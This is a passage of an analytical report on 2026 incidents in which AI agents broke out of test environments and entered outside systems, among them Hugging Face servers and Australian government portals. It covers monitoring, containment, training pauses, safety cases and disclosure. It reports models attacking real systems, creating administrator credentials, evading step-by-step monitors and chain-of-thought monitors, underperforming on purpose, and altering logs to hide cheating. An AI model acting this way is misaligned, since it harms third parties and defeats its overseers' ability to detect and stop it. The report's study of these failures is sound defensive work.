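In the third case, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it recognised that the company was real, but this alerted nobody. Although the transcript recorded the model's conclusion that it had attacked a real system, Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, did not know that the internet connection was open until the July search. Stopping was also partly luck, since the model carried on with the attack most of the time when Anthropic re-ran it from the same point.

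The first search missed a fourth incident. Anthropic had used an AI agent for the search so that it could disclose quickly, and the agent missed a set of transcripts from tests that also turned out to have internet access. Staff found them in August while assembling material for an outside review by METR. One transcript, from January, showed an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaking into third-party systems. The model had tried to abandon the task eight times, which a simple live monitor might have detected.

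Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident in September, after a far larger search of about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, selected 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and, according to Anthropic, no others of similar or worse severity.

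The second search is much stronger evidence than the first, and reassuringly, it found the known cases again. It could still have missed a breach that left no recognisable address in the transcript, and Anthropic's wording does not rule out less serious cases. Claude was also reviewing the work of other Claude models, and Anthropic's tests show that a model's mistaken reasoning can mislead an AI reviewer.

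Stored logs could not have stopped any of these attacks. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), before July the company monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Reviewing transcripts afterwards is still the only way to find breaches that every live check missed, and it works only if the developer has kept the records.

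### Watching what the agent does

To stop a breach, a monitor has to judge an agent's actions while the agent is working. The simplest monitors examine each action separately, but this can fail on long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model in limited internal use that took a series of steps to get round a security scanner. Each step could look acceptable alone, although nobody would have approved the result. OpenAI paused internal access to the model, then restored limited access after adding monitoring that follows the whole sequence of actions.

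Following the sequence is especially difficult in a cybersecurity test, where hacking is the assigned task. Anthropic checked whether the classifiers on its public models would have blocked its first three incidents. They would have, but they triggered within the opening instructions, which described an attack, so they would have stopped the tests themselves. They also flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, including many before the model had reached the internet. A tester needs to know whether the agent is hacking the right machine, and a classifier that detects hacking in general can't show that.

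Anthropic also tried the classifier that checks each action before it runs in Claude Code, its programming tool. The classifier would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic thinks the research model's work looked too much like a normal exercise, which the classifier was instructed not to block.

In August Anthropic built a classifier to detect a model aggressively probing or escaping its test environment, or gaining unexpected internet access. The classifier then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the four incidents. It built them in response to those incidents, so a breach that the designers had not seen would be a better test. The company has not said how often the monitors raise false alarms.

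Any monitor of this kind needs a description of the bounds. None of the prompts in Anthropic's incidents stated which systems were in scope. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to specify the permitted targets and actions in every prompt and to give the monitor the same information.

If a model earns less reward in training whenever a monitor catches a behaviour, it may learn to avoid the monitor while continuing the behaviour. Anthropic says it modified its training classifier to avoid creating this incentive.

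### Reading the model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, known as the chain of thought, before they act. A monitor can read this text and may detect an intention before the model acts on it. In the Hugging Face attack, agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that they were going outside their task.

OpenAI's main plan for detecting future breaches relies on monitoring its models' reasoning. It had long done this for its internal coding agents but had paid less attention to research work. It now aims to cover every workload in which a model is connected to tools. After a monitor finds something concerning, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the paged staff cannot conclusively rule out a problem within another 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under those targets, a serious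 breach would run for at most about an hour after the monitor detected it. In July the agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers over about two days, so stopping them within an hour would have made a large difference.

A model's written reasoning is not always a reliable guide to what it is doing. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because Claude kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic revised that view in September, after researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from points in its transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real and found that it still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and "biased reasoning", meaning that the model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. It concedes that it should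 not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote.

The same reasoning can mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads transcripts after the event, and it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's claims that everything was simulated made the actions seem permissible. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. But it caught the research model's incident only because that model had written about the harm it was causing, and it flagged nothing when shown the actions alone. A developer would therefore do better to run the monitor both with and without the reasoning, although this would cost more and produce more false alarms.

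Newer models may also reveal less in their reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI's testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests undetected, and it sometimes evaded the monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides coded messages in its reasoning.

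These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they concern what Astra can do more than what it tends to do. OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. But if those flags came from a monitor that relies on written reasoning, a model that discloses less in its reasoning would draw fewer of them even if it behaved no better. Tomek Korbak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff quoted by The Stack, said the trend deeply worried him because monitoring the reasoning "has no good substitute now". OpenAI has nonetheless extended its monitoring to all outside customers' use of Astra with tools.

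Developers can accidentally make the problem worse by rewarding or penalising a model's reasoning during training, because the model may then learn to write acceptable reasoning whatever it goes on to do. Anthropic tries to avoid this, but found before the summer that configuration errors had caused a fraction of its training runs to reward or penalise reasoning.

The AI systems that read the transcripts may also make mistakes. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, found that AI-written analysis of the transcripts was often wrong or missing important details. Fortune (2026) concluded that monitoring reasoning may not be a particularly effective defence. That goes somewhat further than the evidence allows, because Greenblatt's team needed an accurate reconstruction of events, whereas a monitor only needs to recognise that something is wrong and call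 a person. But his experience suggests that the person should read the original transcript as well as the monitor's summary.

### Warnings from outside

An outside organisation may notice a breach that the developer has missed, because it sees the effects on its own systems. In AISI's case, a volunteer maintainer refused the malicious code, and a wary member of the public opened it in an isolated environment. Both helped to limit the damage, but the institute's own Tor alert triggered its response.

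PyPI's security systems removed Claude's malicious package, but Anthropic learned of it only from its own search. A host can recognise malware without knowing that an AI system uploaded it, or whose system it was.

Outsiders can also check whether a developer's search was complete. In September, researchers said that OpenAI's agents had used at least ten sites the company had not disclosed, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Such findings usually come too late to stop the activity, but they can reveal gaps in what the developer chose to search.

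### Why most alarms are false

Breaches are rare compared with the number of runs, so even an accurate monitor will raise mostly false alarms. As a hypothetical example, suppose 140,000 runs include 3 real breaches, and a monitor catches 95% of breaches and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless runs. It would raise about 140 false alarms and, on average, just under 3 correct ones.

- Real breaches flagged: 3 × 0.95 = 2.85
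- Harmless runs flagged: 139,997 × 0.001 ≈ 140
- Share of alarms that are real: 2.85 ÷ (2.85 + 140) ≈ 2%

Staff would have to examine about 143 runs to find about 3 breaches. At one hour per run, that would take one person more than three and a half working weeks. An hour may be too short, since the runs in Anthropic's incidents each contained 10 to 34 hours of activity. There would also be a 14% chance that the monitor had missed at least one of the three breaches, if its errors were independent.

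The error rate in the example applies to whole runs. A monitor that wrongly flagged 0.1% of individual actions would do much worse, because a run of 1,000 harmless actions would produce one false alarm on average.

People cannot carry out larger searches alone. If a scan wrongly flagged 0.1% of 481 million transcripts, it would produce about 481,000 false alarms. Anthropic's first scan was deliberately broad and sent 9.2 million transcripts to a second stage. A person spending one minute on each would need more than 150,000 hours, so Anthropic gave that stage to Claude.

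A second check can make the workload manageable. In the example, a second check that kept 95% of the real alarms and only 1% of the false ones would leave about three real alarms and one or two false ones. This assumes that the two checks make different mistakes, but two monitors that read the same misleading reasoning may make the same mistake.

When nearly every alarm is false, staff come to expect the next one to be false. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training environments as false positives. OpenAI's on-call staff let a run continue after an alert in June, one of several missed warnings described in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's new pause rule is a sensible response because the default is now to stop when staff are unsure. But if only 2% of severe alerts were real, most pauses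 would interrupt harmless work, and staff would be under pressure to relax the rule.

False alarms also make it harder to say when a legal deadline begins. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. If discovery meant the first alarm, the developer in the example would start 143 deadlines, 140 of them for false alarms. If it meant confirmation by a person, the deadline would depend on how many reviewers the developer employed. A team that examined ten runs each working day would need about three weeks to review them all, and the 15 days for a real breach near the end of the queue would start only then. A workable rule would probably have to limit the time between an alarm and its review.

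### The missing legal standard

At the end of November 2026, no AI law in the United States or the European Union appeared to set a general standard for how much of their agents' activity developers must log and monitor, or how quickly they must detect a breach. The Next Web points out that the reporting duties all begin when a company knows about an incident, and Anthropic's searches show that finding out can take a lot of work.

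Some laws come close to requiring developers to detect such breaches. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, but lets them choose the method. The EU AI Act requires automatic logging for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in recruitment. Those duties do not yet apply, and a research model is not classed as high-risk merely because it can hack. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must track and report serious incidents, but have no deadline for detecting them. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the internal model that carried out most of the July attack.

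The most detailed logging rules are in cybersecurity law. A 2024 regulation under NIS2 requires cloud providers and certain other digital businesses to monitor their systems and, where appropriate, to log network traffic and the use of privileged accounts. The regulation may cover an AI developer that also provides one of those services. Even then, it does not specifically require the developer to keep or read its agents' transcripts, and it sets no maximum time for detecting a breach.

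For now, the most specific standards are those the developers have set themselves. OpenAI has its 30-minute targets. Anthropic asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to continuously monitor the models' reasoning, actions and network traffic. Neither company has to meet a legal minimum, and a developer that looks less carefully can have fewer incidents to report. If Anthropic had stopped after its first search, it would not have known about the January breach and could not have told the organisations affected.

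## Stopping a breach and deciding when to resume

A developer that finds a breach has to stop it and then decide, days or weeks later, whether the model can run again. Ordinary cybersecurity practice is a good guide to stopping the breach, but it helps much less with deciding when to resume, because a company that expels a human intruder does not normally plan to let the same person back in.

### Containment, step by step

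AI developers have no agreed containment procedure, but the responses of OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI suggest a workable order.

Staff first have to choose between stopping the run that triggered the alarm and stopping every run like it. Stopping one run is enough if the agent acted alone, but staff rarely know at the start whether it did. AISI ended all its runs within an hour. OpenAI widened its stop in stages, from one test on 19 July to all training and use of the research model and its derivatives on 25 July. When agents share a model, a network or a store of files, one can carry on another's work, so it is safer to stop them all, check them and restart the harmless ones. A short stop also sets training back less than it might seem, because developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and can restart from one. In February Anthropic went back to a checkpoint and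 discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model, after signs that the model was learning to cheat on its tasks.

Stopping a whole class of runs requires an up-to-date record of which models are running where. In August OpenAI was still building tools to find and end tests by workload, agent or task. It was also working on a system to end a test automatically if paged staff did not respond.

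After ending the runs, responders should cut network access, or cut it first if the runs are slow to end. They can block only the destinations the agent is known to have used, or block everything. OpenAI's agents had got out through a permitted service, so a list of forbidden addresses would not have contained them. On 20 July the company denied all outbound traffic from the affected research workloads and cut off their access to the package server. It also had to consider inbound traffic, because agents had created public entry points that may have exposed part of its research systems to the internet.

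Responders then revoke either the credentials they know the agent misused or all those it could have read. OpenAI's experience supports revoking all of them. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left on the package server, and used it to issue themselves new administrator credentials. The next day OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, but deleting accounts achieves little while an intruder can still create more. Other organisations' credentials are harder to revoke, because only their owners or the services that issued them can do it.

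The same episode shows why containment needs a separate step for shared storage. The agents that regained access did not have to repeat the original attack, or even run on the same model, because they could read what earlier agents had left. OpenAI disabled 311 repositories that agents had used to exchange messages. In AISI's tests, the shared storage was on GitHub, outside the institute's control. Responders can delete such material, but it is better to copy it and then make it unreadable to agents, because it may be the only record of how the agents worked together.

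Anything an agent leaves on other people's machines can remain after its run ends. In July, agents placed a small program on Hugging Face's servers that checked a public dataset every five seconds for new instructions. Ending the agents' runs would not have removed it. PyPI took down Claude's malicious package, but that did not help the 15 systems that had already run it. Responders therefore have to search the agent's records for every account, file and program it created elsewhere.

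The developer should normally ask the owner or host to clean up these machines, because doing it itself would mean entering them without permission again, possibly with the same stolen passwords. Anthropic worked on repairs with the two organisations it had reached by 30 July. Hosts can close accounts, remove files and search their own logs for activity the developer has missed. The developer should ask them to keep a copy before they delete anything. OpenAI set up a process to preserve, then remove, the files its agents had left on the outside storage service. The Hugging Face credentials among those files led OpenAI to the cause of the intrusion.

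### Stopping at once or keeping the evidence

Responders to an ordinary intrusion sometimes delay containment, because switching off a machine erases the contents of its memory and cutting off an intruder ends the chance to watch what they do next. In the 2012 edition of its incident response guide, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warned that an attacker left in place could spread to other systems, and that an organisation that knowingly allowed this might be liable for attacks on others. OpenAI's decision in June to let the ExploitGym run continue carried the same risk, although its staff did not then know that agents would attack an outside company.

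When the intruder is the developer's own model, there is less reason to delay stopping it. The transcript usually survives the end of the run, and the developer can restart the model from the same point in a sealed environment, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. The developer can then study the model's behavior without leaving it connected to a victim's systems. A re-run cannot recreate everything, particularly other agents' messages and the state of outside websites, so responders should copy the machines and shared files as they stop the run. They can often do both by isolating a machine from the network before switching it off.

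Agents may also tamper with the evidence. OpenAI found that models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from automated graders. It says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. But the outside investigators' copy of the agents' message board was made after agents had gained the ability to edit the board. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommended on 29 September that transcripts be kept in write-once storage, which nobody can alter later. Such storage would remove much of the remaining reason to hesitate before stopping a run.

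### What standard incident response leaves open

NIST's current guide, Special Publication 800-61 Revision 3, dates from April 2025. The 2012 edition described a cycle of preparation, detection and analysis, containment and recovery, and lessons learned. Revision 3 arranges its advice under the six functions of NIST's general cybersecurity framework: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Under "respond", it advises organisations to preserve the integrity of incident data, contain the incident and then eradicate it, and use set criteria to decide when to begin recovery. The steps above fit this framework well, and a developer that followed it would avoid many of the mistakes made in July.

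Eradication, which normally means removing the intruder's software and accounts and fixing the flaw that let them in, is harder to apply. After OpenAI did this on 5 and 6 July, it restarted the tests with the same model and the same impossible tasks, and agents reached the internet by another route within two days. Part of the cause was the model's tendency to look for a way out, which repairing the server did not change. Instructions and safeguards also matter, since OpenAI later found that the tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of OpenAI's public products.

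Stopping an AI system also differs from stopping a human group because the system can have many copies. Arresting or excluding one person weakens a human group because its numbers are limited, but a developer may have thousands of agents running on one model, all with the same tendencies, and can start more by accident. OpenAI therefore had to find every checkpoint and derivative of its research model, move the checkpoints into restricted storage and remove copies from their original locations.

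An AI developer's response to a breach differs most from an ordinary company's at the recovery stage. Both have to restore their systems, but the developer also has to decide whether to resume using the model that caused the breach, so it needs evidence about the model as well as the network. OpenAI took this approach with the long-running model it had suspended from internal use before July. It turned the failures it had seen into new tests, improved the model's training and gave users more control before restoring limited access. Anthropic concedes that its pre-release checks had not revealed the misbehaviour in its incidents. It has since added a test with a deliberate misconfiguration and no legitimate solution, to see whether a model will go out of bounds.

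Someone also needs the authority to stop a run. Security staff can usually isolate an infected laptop without asking permission, but ending a large training run interrupts other people's research. In August OpenAI said it would specify who may pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart.

### The run that did not stop on 20 September

A month after OpenAI announced stricter rules for pausing suspicious runs, an agent in training bypassed its internet restrictions, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The agent had been asked to identify the author of a blog post from a set of clues. When its search tool returned irrelevant results, it probed its network access, found a gap in the filtering and used it to question an outside chatbot.

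OpenAI expected the run to stop automatically. It didn't, which led to confusion about whether staff should have stopped it. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the alert was severe enough for OpenAI's 30-minute pause rule to apply, they took about five times as long as the rule allows.

The agent did no known damage, but the delay matters because in July agents had spread widely through Hugging Face's systems in less than 13 hours. OpenAI's detection had worked well this time, so faster detection alone would not have ended the run. OpenAI has since added blocking controls at two independent layers. It also decided not to resume training this model, even though the training had already penalised the behaviour correctly. A penalty in training is therefore weak evidence that a model will stay within its bounds.

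### The pauses and their conditions

The breaches led to several larger stops. Most affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success.

| What stopped | Trigger | Duration | Stated condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: frontier models in research clusters that could run code or use tools with internet access | The July intrusion | From July, lifted one workload at a time; many Astra workloads still paused on 18 August | Each workload meets new security requirements |
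| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The July intrusion and early evidence of Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Hardened and tested environments, wider monitoring |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Held until 28 August | Smaller runs to test behaviour and safeguards, more evidence of alignment |
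| OpenAI: all other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | The 20 September incident | Until 1 October | Confirmation that the gap is closed, and further attempts to break the system |
| Anthropic: outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own | The incidents found in July | From 23 July; resumed by 31 August | New practices for evaluators |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | The same | Several weeks; some still paused on 31 August | A blocking classifier, with manual review or an updated classifier for some |

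OpenAI's August announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), gave two reasons for slowing down: the Hugging Face intrusion, and preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. We therefore can't tell how long OpenAI would have paused for the breach alone. The announcement also didn't specify what, or how much, would count as "more evidence of alignment", and OpenAI itself decided when it had enough.

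OpenAI kept some development going, including smaller training runs, other research and work on products (Fortune, 2026). It estimates that monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20% of the computing it monitors. Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the July intrusion probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that developers should take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards and need not accept a fixed delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This is a better test of a pause than its length, but it only works if outsiders know the standards. Axios also pointed out that nothing guarantees that OpenAI or Anthropic will take enough time. Anthropic had once promised to pause training if a model's abilities exceeded the company's ability to control it, but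 withdrew that promise in February, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI says it will slow or stop work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard, but it would make that judgement itself.

Anthropic gave more specific conditions for its outside tests. By default, evaluators must use a sealed environment and check the seal before each evaluation. Before testing begins, the model should try to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access. Evaluators should also confirm that each task has a solution. Checking the seal would probably have caught the misunderstanding with Irregular about internet access, and confirming that tasks have solutions addresses one of the main causes of the July intrusion. Anthropic also wants boundaries written as instructions ("You should not access the internet") because a statement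 that the model has no access may be false.

Some of the dates are uncertain. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported the halt, and Reuters wrote that the outside tests had stopped for "several weeks", but Anthropic's post uses those words for the pause in training environments. The post gives no restart date for the outside tests, so it is known only that their halt lasted at most 39 days.

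OpenAI's September pause had the clearest conditions for resuming. To meet them, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet by exploiting previously unknown software flaws and misconfigured services, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI made repairs and restarted training on 1 October. The 11 days in the headline are counted from the incident, but OpenAI at first stopped only the affected run, so the broader pause was probably shorter.

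In the statement The Tribune quotes, OpenAI said it had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing. This does not rule out routes that are difficult to use or that the monitors would notice. The tests were still worth doing because they found weaknesses before training resumed rather than after another breach.

The public learned of the restart only on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. The day before, METR and Redwood Research had published a pilot review from earlier in 2026. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Their review did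 not cover the decision to resume, and OpenAI does not appear to have published an independent check of that decision.

Two later decisions to hold back models had other causes. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it was less honest than its predecessor about its actions and more willing to exceed its instructions. OpenAI treated this separately from the training pause, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, from the newsletter thezvi. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks, and told TechCrunch around the start of December that the decision was unrelated to any safety incident.

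### Safety cases before training

OpenAI now proposes using a safety case as a more demanding basis for starting a training run. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. It divides an overall claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each, so that a reviewer can look for the weakest claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that safety-critical industries have long used the method.

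Feakins and colleagues define a safety case as an argument about deploying a system, while *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also covers development. A developer that wrote safety cases only for products would not have written one for the research model behind most of the July attack, because that model was never meant for release.

OpenAI already had a safety case for the run that went wrong on 20 September. In it, the company assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model could in fact reach the internet. Monitoring seems to have worked as assumed, since a reviewer received an alert, but the run continued anyway. A better case would also have claimed, with supporting test results, that a flagged run stops within a set time. The written case still had some use, because OpenAI could identify which assumption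 had failed and require a fix before resuming.

Under the guidelines of 29 September, a safety case for reinforcement learning should cover training that does not reward cheating, containment that the developer has tested with its own models, and monitoring that can pause a run automatically. The guidelines do not cover the use of models inside the company or by customers. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be difficult to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Aircraft engineers can draw on known failure rates for parts, but a new model may have abilities that nobody has tested.

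By 18 November OpenAI had gone further. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to release. OpenAI now considers training its most advanced models responsible only without live internet access. But an internal advisory group "may" review its decisions, under a board committee's oversight, and the post does not give outsiders a veto.

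Around 1 December OpenAI proposed an industry-wide version of this idea. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass a set threshold of ability. At the first threshold, they would have to show that they could still monitor the model. OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the thresholds.

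A safety case is a better condition than a fixed waiting period because it can fail, but only if someone outside the team that wants to start the run can reject it. thezvi doubts that even full implementation would be enough but considers it a large improvement on current practice. The newsletter also mentions that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a joint safety standards body by early 2027. It could set common requirements for safety cases, although it would belong to the companies it was judging.

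### A model outside its developer's control

All these measures work only if the developer can shut down the machines its model runs on, which it could not do if the model had copied itself elsewhere. No model is known to have copied itself this way outside experiments, so the plans for such an emergency are largely untested.

*The Loss of Control Playbook*, published by Apollo Research in 2025, ranks events by severity and persistence, from "deviation" through "bounded" loss of control to "strict" loss of control, which humans could not reverse. The July intrusion would probably fall at or near the lowest level, since people ended it within days. The playbook's main practical advice is that developers limit where they use a model, which tools it has and what its permissions allow. These limits are sensible prevention, but they help less once copies of the model are running elsewhere.

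*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), from the American research institute RAND, deals more directly with the emergency. It divides the work into detection, escalation to people with authority, and containment. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Michael Vermeer of RAND considered three last resorts: disabling electronics with a high-altitude nuclear explosion, shutting down the global internet, and releasing specialised software to hunt the AI. All three might fail, and the first two would do enormous damage to the people they were meant to protect. His analysis is a strong argument for acting while there are still few copies of the AI and their hosts are known.

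At that stage, authority would be divided among many people. The owner of each machine can switch it off. A cloud company can usually suspend a customer under its terms of service, and an internet provider can block traffic to an address, but neither controls the other's equipment. The developer could give them useful information, such as how to recognise the model's files and which accounts it had used, but could not order them to act.

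Governments have some powers over hosts and networks. In the United States, a judge can authorise the FBI to search and alter infected computers in many districts under one warrant. With court authorisation, the FBI removed hackers' tools from hundreds of email servers in 2021, and later removed malware linked to Chinese state hackers from hundreds of small routers. These operations are the closest precedent for removing a model from household devices. However, the FBI knew what it was looking for, and the malware did not move to new hiding places in response. An American court also cannot authorise removing copies from machines worldwide.

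Emergency laws go further but are much less precise. Section 132 of the UK's Communications Act 2003 allows a minister to have a network or service suspended to protect public safety or national security. Section 706 of the US Communications Act gives the president wartime and emergency powers over communications, but Congress wrote it long before the internet, and how far it applies to the internet is disputed. Shutting down a network would also cut off hospitals, businesses and the people trying to find the model.

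Governments have rehearsed parts of such a response. In 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held two tabletop exercises, in which officials and companies talked through a security incident involving AI. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for CISA to add AI systems to its incident response playbooks. Developers have practised more technical steps, notably in September, when OpenAI's agents tried to break out of its research systems. There appears to be no public record of a developer, cloud companies, network operators and a government practising together how to remove a spreading model. Their plans for dividing the work are mostly untested, and in an emergency they might spend the first hours finding out whom to call.

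## Telling the organisations whose systems were entered

One of OpenAI's agents got into a server at Services Australia, the agency that runs Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare. OpenAI told the agency nearly three months after the intrusion and about a month after learning of it. It wrote to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day, although the agency has a 24-hour cybersecurity centre.

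### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. OpenAI expected the model to use published statistics, but the model had trouble finding them. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes at length from OpenAI's statement, *How we will do better for Australia*, which describes what happened next. The model found a way into the non-public part of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. It ran commands there, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the server. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the model accessed anyone's medical records.

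The agent got in between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June, Australian eastern time, when it was still 18 June in the United States. OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion by 12 August, during the review of old runs that followed the Hugging Face attack. It emailed Services Australia at 2.42 am on 10 September. These times come from documents tabled in the Australian parliament and summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The delay was just under 83 days. Press reports gave 84 because they counted from the American date of the intrusion to the Australian date of the email. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the intrusion, and its security team then knew about it for at least 29 days before the email was sent.

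The email was five paragraphs long. OpenAI explained that a model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. The email also named the statistics page involved, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Much of the coverage focused on the email's tone. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* objected to the sign-off, "Best".

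More seriously, OpenAI wrote in the email that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its later statement lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. An agency that relied on the email would have had little reason to replace its credentials.

OpenAI's legal and security teams used AI to write parts of the email, according to a Guardian Australia report relayed in Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*. Days earlier, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had told a parliamentary committee that he did not think AI had been used but would check. People at OpenAI reviewed the final text and sent it, so they were responsible for its mistakes.

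### How the message travelled inside government

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, meets Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, and does not mention the intrusion |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| 11 September | Staff read the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 14 September | The agency's cybersecurity team begins checking whether the flaw is real |
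| 15 September | The team confirms the flaw, and the agency informs the Australian Signals Directorate, which houses the national cyber security centre |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the intrusion |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, makes the intrusion public |

Services Australia was also slow, taking 12 days to ask for details after OpenAI offered a briefing on 10 September. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, admitted the agency could have managed the inbox better and said the inbox attracted hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The agency had also not noticed the intrusion in June. Albanese said investigators would look at why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*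 (2026).

But the wording of the email probably contributed to the delay. OpenAI introduced the matter as "a security vulnerability identified during our review", and the agency's staff tested whether the vulnerability existed, as security teams normally do when a stranger reports one. That took until 15 September. If OpenAI had said in the first line that an intruder had been inside the server, the staff would have had reason to start with the server's logs and alert the Signals Directorate straight away.

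The meeting on 1 September took place at least 20 days after OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules* reports that Kwon told the committee Altman had not known about the intrusion, although others in the company had. If so, OpenAI had failed to get a warning to the people who needed it, just as it had failed to before restarting the ExploitGym tests in July. A company cannot tell others promptly if its security staff cannot quickly reach the executives who deal with governments.

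### The other Australian systems

OpenAI's review found activity on three more government services. At the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, a model using a public mapping tool received configuration details, logs and other technical information, but no individual crime records. In Victoria, agents found an exposed access key, used it to query a health reporting system, and retrieved configuration details and aggregate survey results from it. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents downloaded statistics that appear to have been public, and tried and failed to get past access controls.

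OpenAI later added a fifth case. TechRadar reports that a model researching bushfires had sent specially constructed queries to the New South Wales parks service's fire history database and worked out details of the database's structure that the service had not meant to reveal.

These cases are much less clear-cut than the Medicare one. OpenAI says it cannot tell how far the Victorian information was supposed to be accessible, because that depends on the health agency's policies. A developer in this position cannot finish its assessment alone, so it should contact the agency before it has a final answer. The failed attempts at the Institute of Health and Welfare were a near miss, but the institute would still want to know about them, since another agent or a criminal might try the same thing.

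### Left to the company's discretion

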